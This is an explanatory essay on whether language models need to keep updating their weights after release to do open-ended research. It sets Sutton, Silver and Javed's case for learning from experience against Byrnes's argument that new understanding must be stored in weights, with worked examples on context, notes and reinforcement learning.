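# Do AI systems need to keep learning after deployment to do open-ended research?

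## How a model can learn: weights, context and notes

Continual learning means gaining lasting knowledge or skill from a stream of experience. People do it all their lives, but large language models, the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it only in part, because developers usually leave the network unchanged after releasing it. *Teaching AI to learn*, an overview from the AI news outlet Transformer, describes how opinion divided in 2025 over how much this matters. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the missing ability a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thought it would be easier to solve than it looks.

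Some researchers think a system must keep changing from its own experience to master an unfamiliar game or produce a new scientific idea. Others think a well-trained network can do both without changing, as long as it has enough to read, has somewhere to keep notes, and is replaced by a new version from time to time.

### What happens before release

A neural network consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and the code that uses them. The weights determine how the network responds to an input, and training adjusts them a little at a time to fit patterns in data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the model does not keep copies of the text it trained on.

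Pre-training is the first stage and usually the largest. The model learns to predict text, written mostly by people, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Four of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) trained on the same 22 trillion tokens. Developers also mix in text that other models generated. Anthropic lists such synthetic text among the training data for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of one 2026 model, and adds that "substantial post-training" followed the pre-training.

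Post-training turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks. Some of this training teaches the model to imitate good example answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system acts, receives a reward, and changes so that rewarded actions become more likely. The reward may come from people's ratings or from a verifier, a procedure such as a proof checker or a test suite that decides whether an output is correct. With a verifier, the model writes many attempts at a problem, the verifier scores them, and training raises the probability of the choices made in the high-scoring attempts. Writing the attempts uses most of the energy. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that attempts by the reasoning models in Olmo 3, an open model family, averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the larger model, generating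 them took 87% of the energy used in its post-training.

Developers now do a lot of RL before release. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pre-training, followed by a shift towards large amounts of RL on top. The ratio of post-training to pre-training varies widely. The larger Olmo 3 model took 1.12 million GPU-hours (one graphics chip running for one hour) to reach the base that its variants share, and the reasoning variant's further post-training took about 97,000, roughly a twelfth as much. Cursor, a company that makes a programming editor, scaled RL 20-fold on an existing pre-trained model, and its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that post-training used more computing power than pre-training had. Practice environments for RL have also become a large expense. Barber and Denain,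 in a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, relay a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year.

A released model has often already learned from the consequences of its own actions, through reinforcement learning (RL) on practice tasks that its developers chose. Both sides can accept that RL works and still disagree about whether it has to continue during use, on the task the system has been given.

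A model's weights usually stop changing when it is released. A model whose weights do not change while it is in use is called a fixed-weight or frozen model, whatever training it had before. In 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted an Anthropic engineer as saying that the company ran Claude 3 by loading the same file, which never changed, onto tens of thousands of identical servers. Transformer notes that telling such a model it did a good job has no effect on its weights.

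### Context and notes

A model with fixed weights can still change its behaviour, because its output also depends on its context, which is the text and other input it can read at a given moment, including its own earlier output. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) writes the behaviour as π_θ(· | c), the probabilities of the possible outputs given the weights θ and the context c. If θ is fixed, all adaptation has to come through the input, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) builds its agents on this premise. In-context learning is a change in behaviour caused by what is in the context, with the weights unchanged. A model that sees three examples of an odd date format and then writes the fourth correctly has learned in context.

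The context window limits how much a model can read at once. For Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the limit is a million tokens, or about a dozen novels. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) calls the exchanges within one context window a session. When the session ends, the model loses what it picked up in context.

Notes carry information past that point. The harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. It can save text and put it back into the context later. With the memory tool that Anthropic offers developers, Claude checks a folder before starting a task and can create, read, update and delete files there. The developer's own software performs each operation. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that developers can export and manage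 the memories because they are ordinary files. SiliconANGLE reports that in Claude's chat product, the model saves memories during a conversation, so a deadline that a user mentions in one chat is available at the start of the next.

How much a model gains from notes depends on its weights, because it learned to write and use notes in training before release, partly through RL. Cursor trained this skill in Composer 1.5 through RL by requiring the model to write a useful summary of its work whenever its context ran out. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, a persistent file memory improved Fable 5's play in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved the play of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

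### Changing the weights after release

Online reinforcement learning (RL) updates a system's weights from its current experience while it is in use. (*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a 2026 comparison of update methods, uses the term more loosely for RL between the stages of a training sequence.) *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a commercial example. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions with its current model, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result, and releases a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, as often as every five hours. Cursor reports a shorter cycle for its code-completion model, taking up to two hours to release a checkpoint and gather enough user data for the next update.

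Test-time training updates a model's weights only on the task it is currently solving, and often discards the update afterwards. Any weight update carries some risk of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it trains on new material. Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, a decline in the network's ability to learn anything new.

The slowest way for a model to learn from experience is for its developer to train the next version on it. ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Some experience is not used for training. Anthropic keeps customers' traffic with its strongest models for 30 days and says it will not train new Claude models on it.

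| Route | How fast it acts | How long it lasts | How much it holds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | At once | Until the session ends | One context window, a million tokens for Claude Fable 5.1 | No training, but a charge for every token the model reads |
| Saved notes | As soon as the harness puts them in the context, often in the next conversation | Until someone edits or deletes them | A store of almost any size, though the model can use only what fits in the window at one time | Storage and search, plus the cost of reading |
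| Weight updates during use | After each batch of attempts in experiments; about five hours at Cursor | Until later training overwrites them or the developer restores the old weights | Hard to measure; takes up no context | Training, data collection and tests for damage to other abilities |
| Retraining for the next version | Weeks to months | As long as that version is in use, and often longer through its successors | The most: pre-training alone can cover trillions of tokens | The most: 8.34 million GPU-hours to develop the Olmo 3 family |

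Context is cheap compared with training, but an agent that rereads a long history at every step can still be expensive to run. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, or $0.20 for text cached from an earlier read. An agent that reads 500,000 tokens of history at each of 100 steps reads 50 million tokens. This costs $400 at full price, or about $14 if every read after the first comes from the cache.

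Weight updates can be small too. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a few added weights on top of frozen ones, and according to Transformer, such an adapter needs only as much memory as one short phone video. Updating often, or differently for each user, is still expensive and technically difficult, according to the essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* Retraining also takes more computing than the final run alone. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and other development work made up 82% of the GPU-hours behind Olmo 3. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax.

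### One choice, learned two ways

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between a weight update and a note. A system chooses between two buttons, A and B, and a single weight θ controls the choice:

P(A) = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

At θ = 0 it presses A half the time. Suppose it presses A, and A pays 1. The baseline, roughly the payoff to expect on average, is 0.5. The step size, which sets how strongly one result moves the weight, is 1. The simplest form of RL, the policy gradient, changes θ by the step size, times the reward minus the baseline, times the slope of log P(A). That slope equals 1 − P(A), so the change is

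1 × (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.

θ moves from 0 to 0.25, and P(A) from 0.50 to about 0.56. If the system keeps pressing A and A keeps paying, P(A) needs 20 such steps to pass 0.90.

The system could instead keep θ at 0 and save a note that reads "A paid". If earlier training left it with a second weight, w = 3, that is added to θ whenever such a note is in the context, then P(A) = sigmoid(θ + w). P(A) rises at once to about 0.95, though neither weight has changed. Deleting the note returns P(A) to 0.50, whereas the change to θ = 0.25 would have remained.

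A weight update can work as fast as a note, since a step size of 12 would also have taken P(A) to 0.95 in one update. But the payout may have been luck, and a large step makes the weights depend heavily on that one result, whereas small steps average over many. A note can mislead just as badly after one lucky payout, though anyone who spots the mistake can fix it by editing a line. The note also depends on w, because if w were 0, the words "A paid" would change nothing. A real network has billions of weights, not two, so an update meant to favour A can also disturb unrelated answers.

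### Three questions and two tests

Writers disagree about what counts as learning. Transformer reserves the word for changes to the weights, so by its definition a model with fixed weights and notes does not learn. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning in classical neural networks as adapting the parameters to a sequence of tasks or changing data, but for agents built on language models it also accepts lasting changes in the harness. Pacchiardi and colleagues count adaptation within a single session but exclude new versions from the developer, because these are not continuous, automatic responses to experience. In *Continual Learning in Transition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require the change to persist. A longer search for the answer to one query may improve that answer, but it usually leaves the system as it was. If learning by any route counts, a fixed-weight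 system with notes clearly can learn, and the remaining dispute is whether its weights must also change.

Is updating a model's weights during use necessary for open-ended research or merely useful, and for which abilities? A single fixed-weight system that can do the research would show that updates during use are unnecessary. A fixed-weight system's failure is much weaker evidence that they are necessary, because a better harness or a better pre-trained model might have succeeded. Testing whether updates are useful requires comparing the same model on the same tasks, with and without them, at similar cost. An ability might also depend on new weights that can wait until the next version of the model.

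Whether a model needs weight updates can depend on the ability. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gave a fixed-weight agent an external memory of verdicts and corrections. With the model Mistral Large, the agent succeeded on a single try 2.6 times as often as a version that could only look things up in an unchanging store. That kind of improvement doesn't require weight updates. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes from its experiments that different kinds of change in the world call for different kinds of update. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* grants that a human mathematician may pick up a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model may still reach new insights there.

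One test relevant to the dispute is transfer to unfamiliar games, where transfer means using what a system learned on some tasks to do better at others. The system plays a game that its training did not include, has to work out the rules and often the goal by playing, and is scored on how well and how quickly it succeeds. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone, where earlier Claude models had struggled even with extra tools. That is a real advance in vision and in playing over long periods, but the game dates from 2004 and players' guides to it are all over the web, so pre-training very likely covered it and it probably doesn't count as unfamiliar.

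Open-ended research is the harder test because the researcher must also choose the questions, form new concepts and judge which results matter. Proving a conjecture that someone else has stated is only part of this work, however difficult the proof. A proof checker can settle whether the proof is correct, but no verifier exists for whether a question was worth asking. Research can also outlast a model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1. A week's work on a proof fits within the life of one version, while a research programme of several years would span many, and each could be trained on the records that earlier ones left.

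## The case for learning from one's own experience

The best-known advocates of learning during use are Richard Sutton, David Silver and Khurram Javed. Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, helped found the field of reinforcement learning (RL) and won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go in 2016. Javed was Sutton's student and now runs a company with him.

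Sutton regards his position as the ordinary one. In *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, he says that before the current boom nobody would have needed the phrase "continual learning", because all learning is continual. He also distrusts human knowledge as a foundation for AI. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" argues that methods that improve with more computing power eventually beat methods that have researchers' knowledge built in. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) points out that large language models share features of both kinds, since they scale with computing power but take their knowledge from human text.

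### Four features of the "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that high-quality human data is running out and cannot contain a theorem or technology that nobody has discovered yet. They say new data has to come from the agent's own actions, so that the data improves as the agent does. A strong agent would soon outgrow any fixed method of producing synthetic data. Their main example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning with a formal proof system, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

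They expect the agents of this era to differ from a chatbot in four ways. First, an agent would have a single stream of experience lasting months or years, whereas a chatbot has many short conversations and carries little from one to the next. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and diet over many months and adjust its advice. A science agent could work towards a new material, accepting steps with no short-term benefit.

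It would also act on and observe its environment, rather than only exchange text with a person. It would run code, operate a computer through the ordinary screen interface, point a telescope or control a robotic arm in a laboratory.

Grounded rewards are based on an action's consequences, whereas most chatbot training has relied on people's opinions of an action before its consequences are known. For a cake recipe, a grounded reward could come from someone who has eaten the cake, rather than from an expert who has only read the recipe. Silver and Sutton think that judging actions in advance limits an agent's performance, because the agent can't learn a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. People would still set the goals. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and step counts, and the reward would be adjusted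 according to how satisfied the user was later.

The last feature is planning from experience. The agent would build a world model, which predicts the results of the agent's actions, and correct it whenever a prediction is wrong. Silver and Sutton worry that a system trained to imitate human reasoning inherits human mistakes. A system trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained physics in theistic terms, and one trained on thought from 300 years ago might have explained it in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond each of those frameworks by running experiments.

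Very little of this requires the weights to change during use. Developers can supply grounded actions and rewards in RL before release, and a model can correct a prediction in its context. Even the long stream does not clearly require it, because Silver and Sutton say in a footnote that an RL system may adapt "by any means" and give adaptation in context as an example. An agent with fixed weights and years of good notes would meet that definition. They do warn that a fixed AI system can become "maladapted" when a pandemic or a scientific discovery changes the world, but a model that reads about the discovery can at least partly adjust without new weights.

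### A world too big to learn in advance

Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) gives a stronger reason to keep changing the weights. The hypothesis is that the world is far more complex than any agent in it. An agent has a limited number of weights, so it can store only an approximation of the world, and the approximation that works best in one place or period won't be the best in the next. An agent that stops learning has to use one compromise approximation everywhere. This is true even if the rules of the world never change, because the agent keeps encountering different parts of it. In his MIT lecture, Sutton gave the example of other people. Their minds are as complex as the agent's own, so it could never model them fully, even if it modeled nothing else.

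Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) express the hypothesis mathematically in *The World Is Bigger!*. They make the agent part of its environment, like a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose simple rules can carry out any computation. The environment is therefore larger than the agent, however large the agent grows. The agent's objective is "interactivity", the ability to keep behaving in more complex ways that it can still predict from past experience. In their experiments, they measure interactivity by how much lower the prediction error is when an agent keeps learning than when it stops.

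In this setting, any agent that stops learning does worse than it could have. I find this less surprising than it sounds, because the score measures the benefit of continued learning, so stopping is unlikely to raise it.

The result also concerns the agent's internal state, meaning whatever it carries from one step to the next. Lewandowski and colleagues compare this state to a network's weights, but a context window or a file of notes fits the definition too. Their experiments also raise a problem for current technology, because deep nonlinear networks, which include every large language model, had difficulty sustaining interactivity. Deep linear networks sustained more of it as they grew, although they can represent much less.

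### Black or white

A much simpler example predates the hypothesis. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that a learner can gain from constant adjustment, called tracking, even when the world doesn't change. Koop's *Investigating Experience* (2008) gives the details. An agent wanders among twenty positions, ten adjacent black ones and ten adjacent white ones. At each step it either moves at random to a neighbouring position or looks at the colour where it stands. It has to predict the probability that a look will show black.

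As in the example of the two buttons, the agent has a single weight, w, and its predicted probability of black is y = sigmoid(w). After each look, it sets s to 1 for black or 0 for white and adds α(s − y) to w, where α is the step size. Its loss at each look is −ln of the probability it gave to the colour it then saw, so a confident mistake produces a large loss.

If α shrinks towards zero, the agent settles on the best fixed prediction. Half the positions are black, so that prediction is 0.5, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, each time the agent looks.

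Suppose instead that α stays at 4. The agent starts at w = 0 and sees black, so w rises to 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2 and the prediction rises to 0.88. The loss on a second black look is 0.13, and the prediction rises to 0.92. When the agent enters the white region, the loss on its first look is 2.56, nearly four times that of the fixed predictor. The update then lowers the prediction to 0.23, so the loss on the next white look is 0.26. Because the agent seldom crosses between regions, its total loss is lower than the fixed predictor's.

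To see whether recent observations held in context would do the same job, suppose a frozen predictor stores the last colour it saw and always predicts that colour again, with a confidence fixed during training. If the twenty positions form a loop, the colour changes between one look and the next about 2% of the time for an agent that spends 80% of its steps looking, 6% for one that looks on half its steps, and 13% for one that looks on a fifth. The table compares the average loss calculated from these percentages with the loss Koop measured over 30 runs of 200,000 steps per setting.

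| Share of steps spent looking | Best fixed prediction (Koop) | Tracking, best step size (Koop) | Frozen rule that remembers one colour (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

A predictor that remembers one colour does as well as tracking or slightly better, without changing any weights during use. The tracking agent had to change its weight because it had no other memory. Koop likewise says that an agent with room for a large enough representation could solve the task completely. The example therefore shows that a predictor should carry something over from recent experience, but not whether it should store it in its weights or elsewhere.

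Koop's second test, Go on a 5 × 5 board, is a stronger challenge to relying on context. One program learned a single set of weights from many practice games and kept it fixed. The second started each game knowing nothing and learned as it played, by simulating games onward from each position it reached. The second program won most of their games, even though it had learned less overall. Koop gives a position in which Black has to play in the corner to make its stones safe from capture. The first program plays in the centre because central moves are usually good, while the second learns that the corner wins this game.

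Both programs had access to the whole board, but the fixed one lost because its few simple features couldn't make use of that information. It is unclear how far this carries over to a language model with billions of weights, which can respond to its context in much more varied ways. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero kept its weights fixed during matches and adapted to each position by searching ahead, and it played far better than any program of Koop's time. Koop's best player combined stable long-term weights with short-term ones that tracked the current game, which is somewhat like a frozen model with a good working memory.

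### The OaK architecture

Tracking works only with a suitable step size. In the colour problem, the best value Koop tried was 8 when the agent looked often and 4 when it looked less often. A very large value made the agent's prediction so confident that it took many looks to reverse. A network with billions of weights may need a different step size for each. Sutton, Koop and Silver tested IDBD, an algorithm that learns step sizes from experience. It had a large effect on the colour problem but only a small one on a similar problem where settling on one answer was best.

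Sutton's proposal for a complete agent, OaK, takes this idea much further. The name stands for "options and knowledge". According to the abstract in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), every component learns continually, every weight has its own learned step size, and the agent keeps creating new abstractions in five steps. In the MIT lecture Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and imagined it asking whether it could get a toy's sound to happen again. With a rattle, the steps might go like this:

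1. **Feature.** The agent picks out something in its experience, such as the rattling sound.
2. **Subtask.** It sets itself the problem of making that feature occur.
3. **Option.** By trial and error it learns a way of behaving that solves the subtask, here grasping and shaking, and learns when to stop. Researchers call such a package an option.
4. **Model.** It learns what the option leads to, including the situation afterwards and the reward along the way.
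5. **Planning.** It uses the model to choose between options as if each were a single move. If the sound brings a parent, it can plan to shake the rattle without considering every movement of its fingers.

Planning then gives the agent material for more abstract features, and the steps begin again. *The FOAK Cycle for Model-based Life-long Learning*, Sutton's 2020 forerunner of OaK, describes this as an endless cycle of problems and solutions. The agent chooses its own subtasks, which makes OaK relevant to open-ended research. OaK is also a more specific proposal for choosing questions and forming concepts than anything in the "era of experience" essay.

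The experiments are still small. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested the steps from subtask to planning in a gridworld, a simple maze with four rooms. Its subtasks took into account the ordinary reward an agent collects or gives up while pursuing them, and the resulting options seemed better suited to planning than the alternatives. But the paper ran the steps one after another and left running them all together, which OaK requires, for later work.

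The main obstacle is that OaK needs networks that can keep learning reliably. Sutton told his MIT audience in May 2026 that "we don't have it yet", which was the main reason he could not show large-scale examples. In the Sequoia interview he was more optimistic, calling catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps renewing little-used parts of a network. Sutton wants all this learning to happen in the weights. An agent with fixed weights could in principle save its options as programs and its models of them as notes, but nobody knows whether the cycle would keep producing deeper abstractions that way.

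### Discovery needs evaluation

In a June 2026 talk, "AI Creativity and Discovery", Sutton made a more direct claim about language models, reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real*. He argued that discovery requires a system to produce different options, test them, and keep the ones that work, as evolution, science and RL do. In his view, a generative model trained by supervised learning, which means learning to reproduce examples, produces plenty of variation but cannot tell which of its new outputs are good. Such a model may happen on a valuable idea, Sutton says, but "if its value is unrecognized, it flickers away and is lost".

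This seems right for a model that only imitates and never checks its work, but few leading systems in 2026 fit that description. RL before release has already shaped which outputs they tend to produce, and during use a verifier can test new outputs while the harness saves those that pass. A model that writes 1,000 candidate programs, tests them all and puts the best ten into its context for the next round has variation, evaluation and retention without any change to its weights.

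Sutton largely accepts this. He limits his criticism to models that don't evaluate their output at runtime, and he describes several AI systems, including AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaFold, AlphaProof and Claude Code, as capable of "true creativity and true discovery". The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds* (2026) argues that these examples refute his verdict on language models.

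Of the three examples, Claude Code most weakens the argument that discovery requires learning after deployment. It is Anthropic's programming agent, a language model in a harness that can run code and check whether it works, and the model's weights don't change during a session. If it is capable of true discovery, then discovery doesn't require online weight updates, at least in programming. AlphaProof is less clear, because although it shows what reinforcement learning against a proof checker can do, it kept training while it attempted the hardest Olympiad problems. Its results therefore don't show that a system with fixed weights would have been enough. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned mainly from structures that people had already measured, so it is an odd example to use in an argument against supervised learning.

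Sutton has another argument that does concern the weights. A network's random starting weights give it variety to build on, but training uses up that variety and the network becomes rigid. He wants systems that keep trying out new internal structure and discard what fails. Sampling more outputs from a frozen model gives a different kind of variety, because every output still comes from the same learned features. It is harder to tell whether those features are enough for a new scientific concept than whether the system can evaluate its work.

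Every approach has trouble with evaluation where no verifier exists, as in choosing which open conjectures deserve the effort. Online RL has this problem too because it needs a reward. Silver and Sutton would take the reward from measurements, such as the tensile strength of a new material. This works when the goal is a stronger material, but it helps less in deciding whether a concept was worth forming. They acknowledge that earlier RL agents never moved from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. OaK would judge a concept by how much it improves the agent's planning, an attractive idea that has not yet been tested on anything like real research.

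### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

Two young companies are trying to build systems of this kind. One is Oak Lab, which Sutton and Javed founded in July 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, programmer John Carmack's AI company. Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" in the announcement, as quoted in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that the lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and that its long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much as a couple of LED bulbs use.

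Oak Lab's first research post, described in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), is about an algorithm called NetworkIDBD. In the lab's test, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in the data, while stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, also fit the noise. This is progress on learning step sizes, which OaK needs, but a working OaK agent is still a long way off.

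Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is much richer. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, puts its value at $5 billion and says the company wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The company calls for RL "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*), which it will train on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. It appears to have published no research results yet.

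## The case that new understanding has to be stored in the weights

Most of Sutton and Silver's reasons for learning from experience are compatible with a fixed-weight model that learns through its context. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety and studies how brains learn, argued in a 2026 essay that learning through context cannot replace updating the weights. He wrote that "you can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn", meaning that imitating others cannot teach a network to keep learning.

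Byrnes wants to explain the kind of learning that takes a game-playing program from random weights to expert play, or turns a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old authority in some field. He considers this more demanding than remembering facts, and says no set of notes would let the 15-year-old skip the twenty years.

### One network watching another learn

Byrnes's main example uses the deep Q network, a DeepMind program from 2013 that learned Atari games from the screen's pixels. It estimates how much reward each move will lead to, and it keeps adjusting its weights to bring those estimates closer to what happens. Byrnes imagines training a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all large language models, to predict a deep Q network's next move as that network learns the game *Breakout* over a million steps. The transformer's weights are then frozen, and it plays on alone. The deep Q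 network would have kept improving, but Byrnes thinks the transformer would not, even with every move so far in its context.

1. Continual learning in the strong sense builds new skills and concepts on top of earlier ones for as long as the learner runs.
2. The deep Q network does this with a rule that changes its weights, and each change depends on the ones before it.
3. A frozen transformer can change only its activations, the temporary numbers that it computes from its context.
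4. To keep improving as the deep Q network would, it has to reproduce in its activations what millions of weight changes do in a different network.
5. No transformer that training could find in practice can do this, even if it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning along the way.
6. So the only practical way to get the result of a long learning process is to run that process, with real changes to real weights.

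The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which is a claim about what happens in practice. Byrnes grants that a perfect imitator, with unlimited computing power to consider every possible program, would work out the deep Q network's learning rule and run it. But training a transformer searches only what its layers can compute, which is a much narrower set of possibilities.

The fourth premise is easier to dispute. A system can get good at *Breakout* without repeating the deep Q network's million steps. A person who has heard the advice to tunnel through the side of the wall and bounce the ball along the top can skip most of those steps, and so can a model that read this advice in pre-training. The premise is much stronger for knowledge that nobody has written down yet, because a system can't shorten the process by reading.

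Byrnes grants that language models can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. He denies that they can imitate Joe's learning over that month in a way that would carry over to years spent building a field that is absent from the training data. He doesn't claim that language models are unintelligent or that they cannot scale to superintelligence.

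Leading models are also trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning (RL), so the claim would matter less if it applied only to imitation. In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes says he thinks RL before release also cannot teach a frozen model to keep learning in the strong sense. The fifth premise supports this view because it concerns what a frozen transformer can do, however it was trained.

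Even if all six steps hold, they don't show that a model has to update its weights during use. Byrnes says language models training repeatedly on their own output would count as continual learning by his definition, because their weights would change. He doubts this would produce new concepts, but treats that as a separate question.

### A sealed data centre and a missing branch of mathematics

To show the kind of knowledge he has in mind, Byrnes imagines a large group of brilliant people living for 100 years in a sealed building, with a virtual world to work in and no news from outside. He expects whoever opens the door to find new sciences and new schools of philosophy. He then imagines language models with fixed weights in the same building. Dario Amodei has suggested that longer context might be enough for them to keep learning, but Byrnes thinks they would make little progress of this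 kind, though they might match what the people could do in a minute, because a minute is too short for anyone to absorb many new concepts.

The comparison is deliberately a little unfair. The people's brains can change over the century while the models' weights stay fixed, because Byrnes wants to isolate what context alone can do. A fairer comparison would set the sealed humans against a data centre that also trains new models on what the old ones found.

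The other thought experiment could be run in practice. Developers would train a language model on data from before linear algebra existed, or on modern data with everything related to it filtered out. Linear algebra is the study of matrices, which are grids of numbers, and how they act on vectors, which are lists of numbers. The developers would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks in the model's context and ask it hard questions that the books do not answer. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail to build on the material.

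Byrnes thinks new understanding has to be stored in the weights because ideas depend on one another. A sentence about eigenvectors makes no sense to someone who hasn't grasped matrix multiplication, and the explanation of matrix multiplication uses other unfamiliar terms. A student gets through this in weeks or months because her brain changes as she reads, so a sentence that meant nothing in the first week is clear in the fifth. If she could send her notes back to her earlier self, they would help about as much as an unread textbook. Byrnes makes the same point with an adult from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 textbooks and asked for a cheaper laser scanner. The man can't understand the first entry he opens, on the safe energy of pulsed lasers, because he doesn't know what a laser is.

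Byrnes supports the prediction with everyday evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar concepts, and models struggle more in private codebases full of unusual conventions. This suggests that having knowledge in the weights helps, which few people deny, but not that knowledge has to be there. Byrnes also says that mathematicians have not seen language models produce useful new conceptual frameworks, a claim that can now be tested against the AI proofs of late 2026.

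### Serial depth

The most technical part of the dispute is about how many reasoning steps a transformer can perform in sequence. A transformer passes each token through a stack of L layers, and each layer can use what the layer below computed for that token and earlier ones, but information never travels down the stack. The model can read a whole textbook in parallel, but before it writes its first token, it can make at most L inferences from the text, each building on the last. If understanding matrices takes some of those layers, fewer are left for understanding eigenvectors.

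A model can carry out a longer chain of steps by writing, because the top layer's result determines the next token, which then enters the bottom layer as new input. A model with L layers that generates T tokens can chain up to about T × L steps. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, it could in principle chain a million steps, as many as the deep Q network took in Byrnes's example.

However, information from the top layers can return to the bottom layers only through the chosen token. If the vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, so 10,000 of them carry about 21 kilobytes. The 2013 deep Q network had roughly 680,000 weights, or 2.7 megabytes at the usual precision, and every update could change all of them. The transformer does keep far richer activations for every token it has read, but only the higher layers can use the results of deep processing directly,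 and the bottom layers receive little more than the words.

Byrnes concludes that the model processes the context "with fresh eyes" on each pass through the network. He treats the model's own reasoning so far as a few more pages of the textbook. If the model could not understand the textbook, it will not understand the new pages either, because the same weights have to write and read them. He even says that no text could explain eigenvectors, within a single pass, to a model that has never encountered linear algebra.

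One reader replied that a model could learn to write explanations that its own early layers can absorb quickly. For example, it might work out over many tokens what a matrix does, then write a short, well-chosen description. When it reads the full stop at the end, even a fairly low layer may form a useful summary of the idea, which the model can look up when processing later tokens. The reader compared these stored activations to updated weights, since both change how the network treats the next token. RL could train the skill by rewarding attempts in which the explanations helped. It could also teach the model to notice when an explanation isn't helping and try another.

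A small example helps to separate the two positions. To multiply the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) by the vector (1, 1), a model computes 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3 for the first entry and 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 for the second, which gives (3, 3). This result points in the same direction as (1, 1) and is three times as long, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix. A model that knows only arithmetic could follow these steps line by line, and it would do just as well if each line were new to it.

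Byrnes accepts that a model can follow rules in this way, as a person can carry out a computer program by hand without knowing what it is for. He denies that the model would think of looking for eigenvectors when a new problem required them. To do that, it would need to have the concept available quickly, alongside many others, before anyone had mentioned it.

Serial depth limits what a model can work out from scratch in one pass. But a good explanation leaves less to work out, and what remains might fit within the limit. The argument from layers therefore supports Byrnes's claim about all possible texts but doesn't prove it.

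The reply also has a gap, because RL reinforces what already works some of the time and so can improve explanations only if the model occasionally writes one that helps. Cursor's training of Composer 1.5 to summarise its own work shows that RL can improve a model's notes, but those notes were about programming, which the model already understood. The reader who proposed the idea conceded that current models are bad at writing such explanations and that RL would be an inefficient way to teach the skill, and by the end of the exchange he found the idea somewhat less plausible. He also suggested that AI research may not need anything as deep as a new linear algebra, because so much useful work remains within existing concepts.

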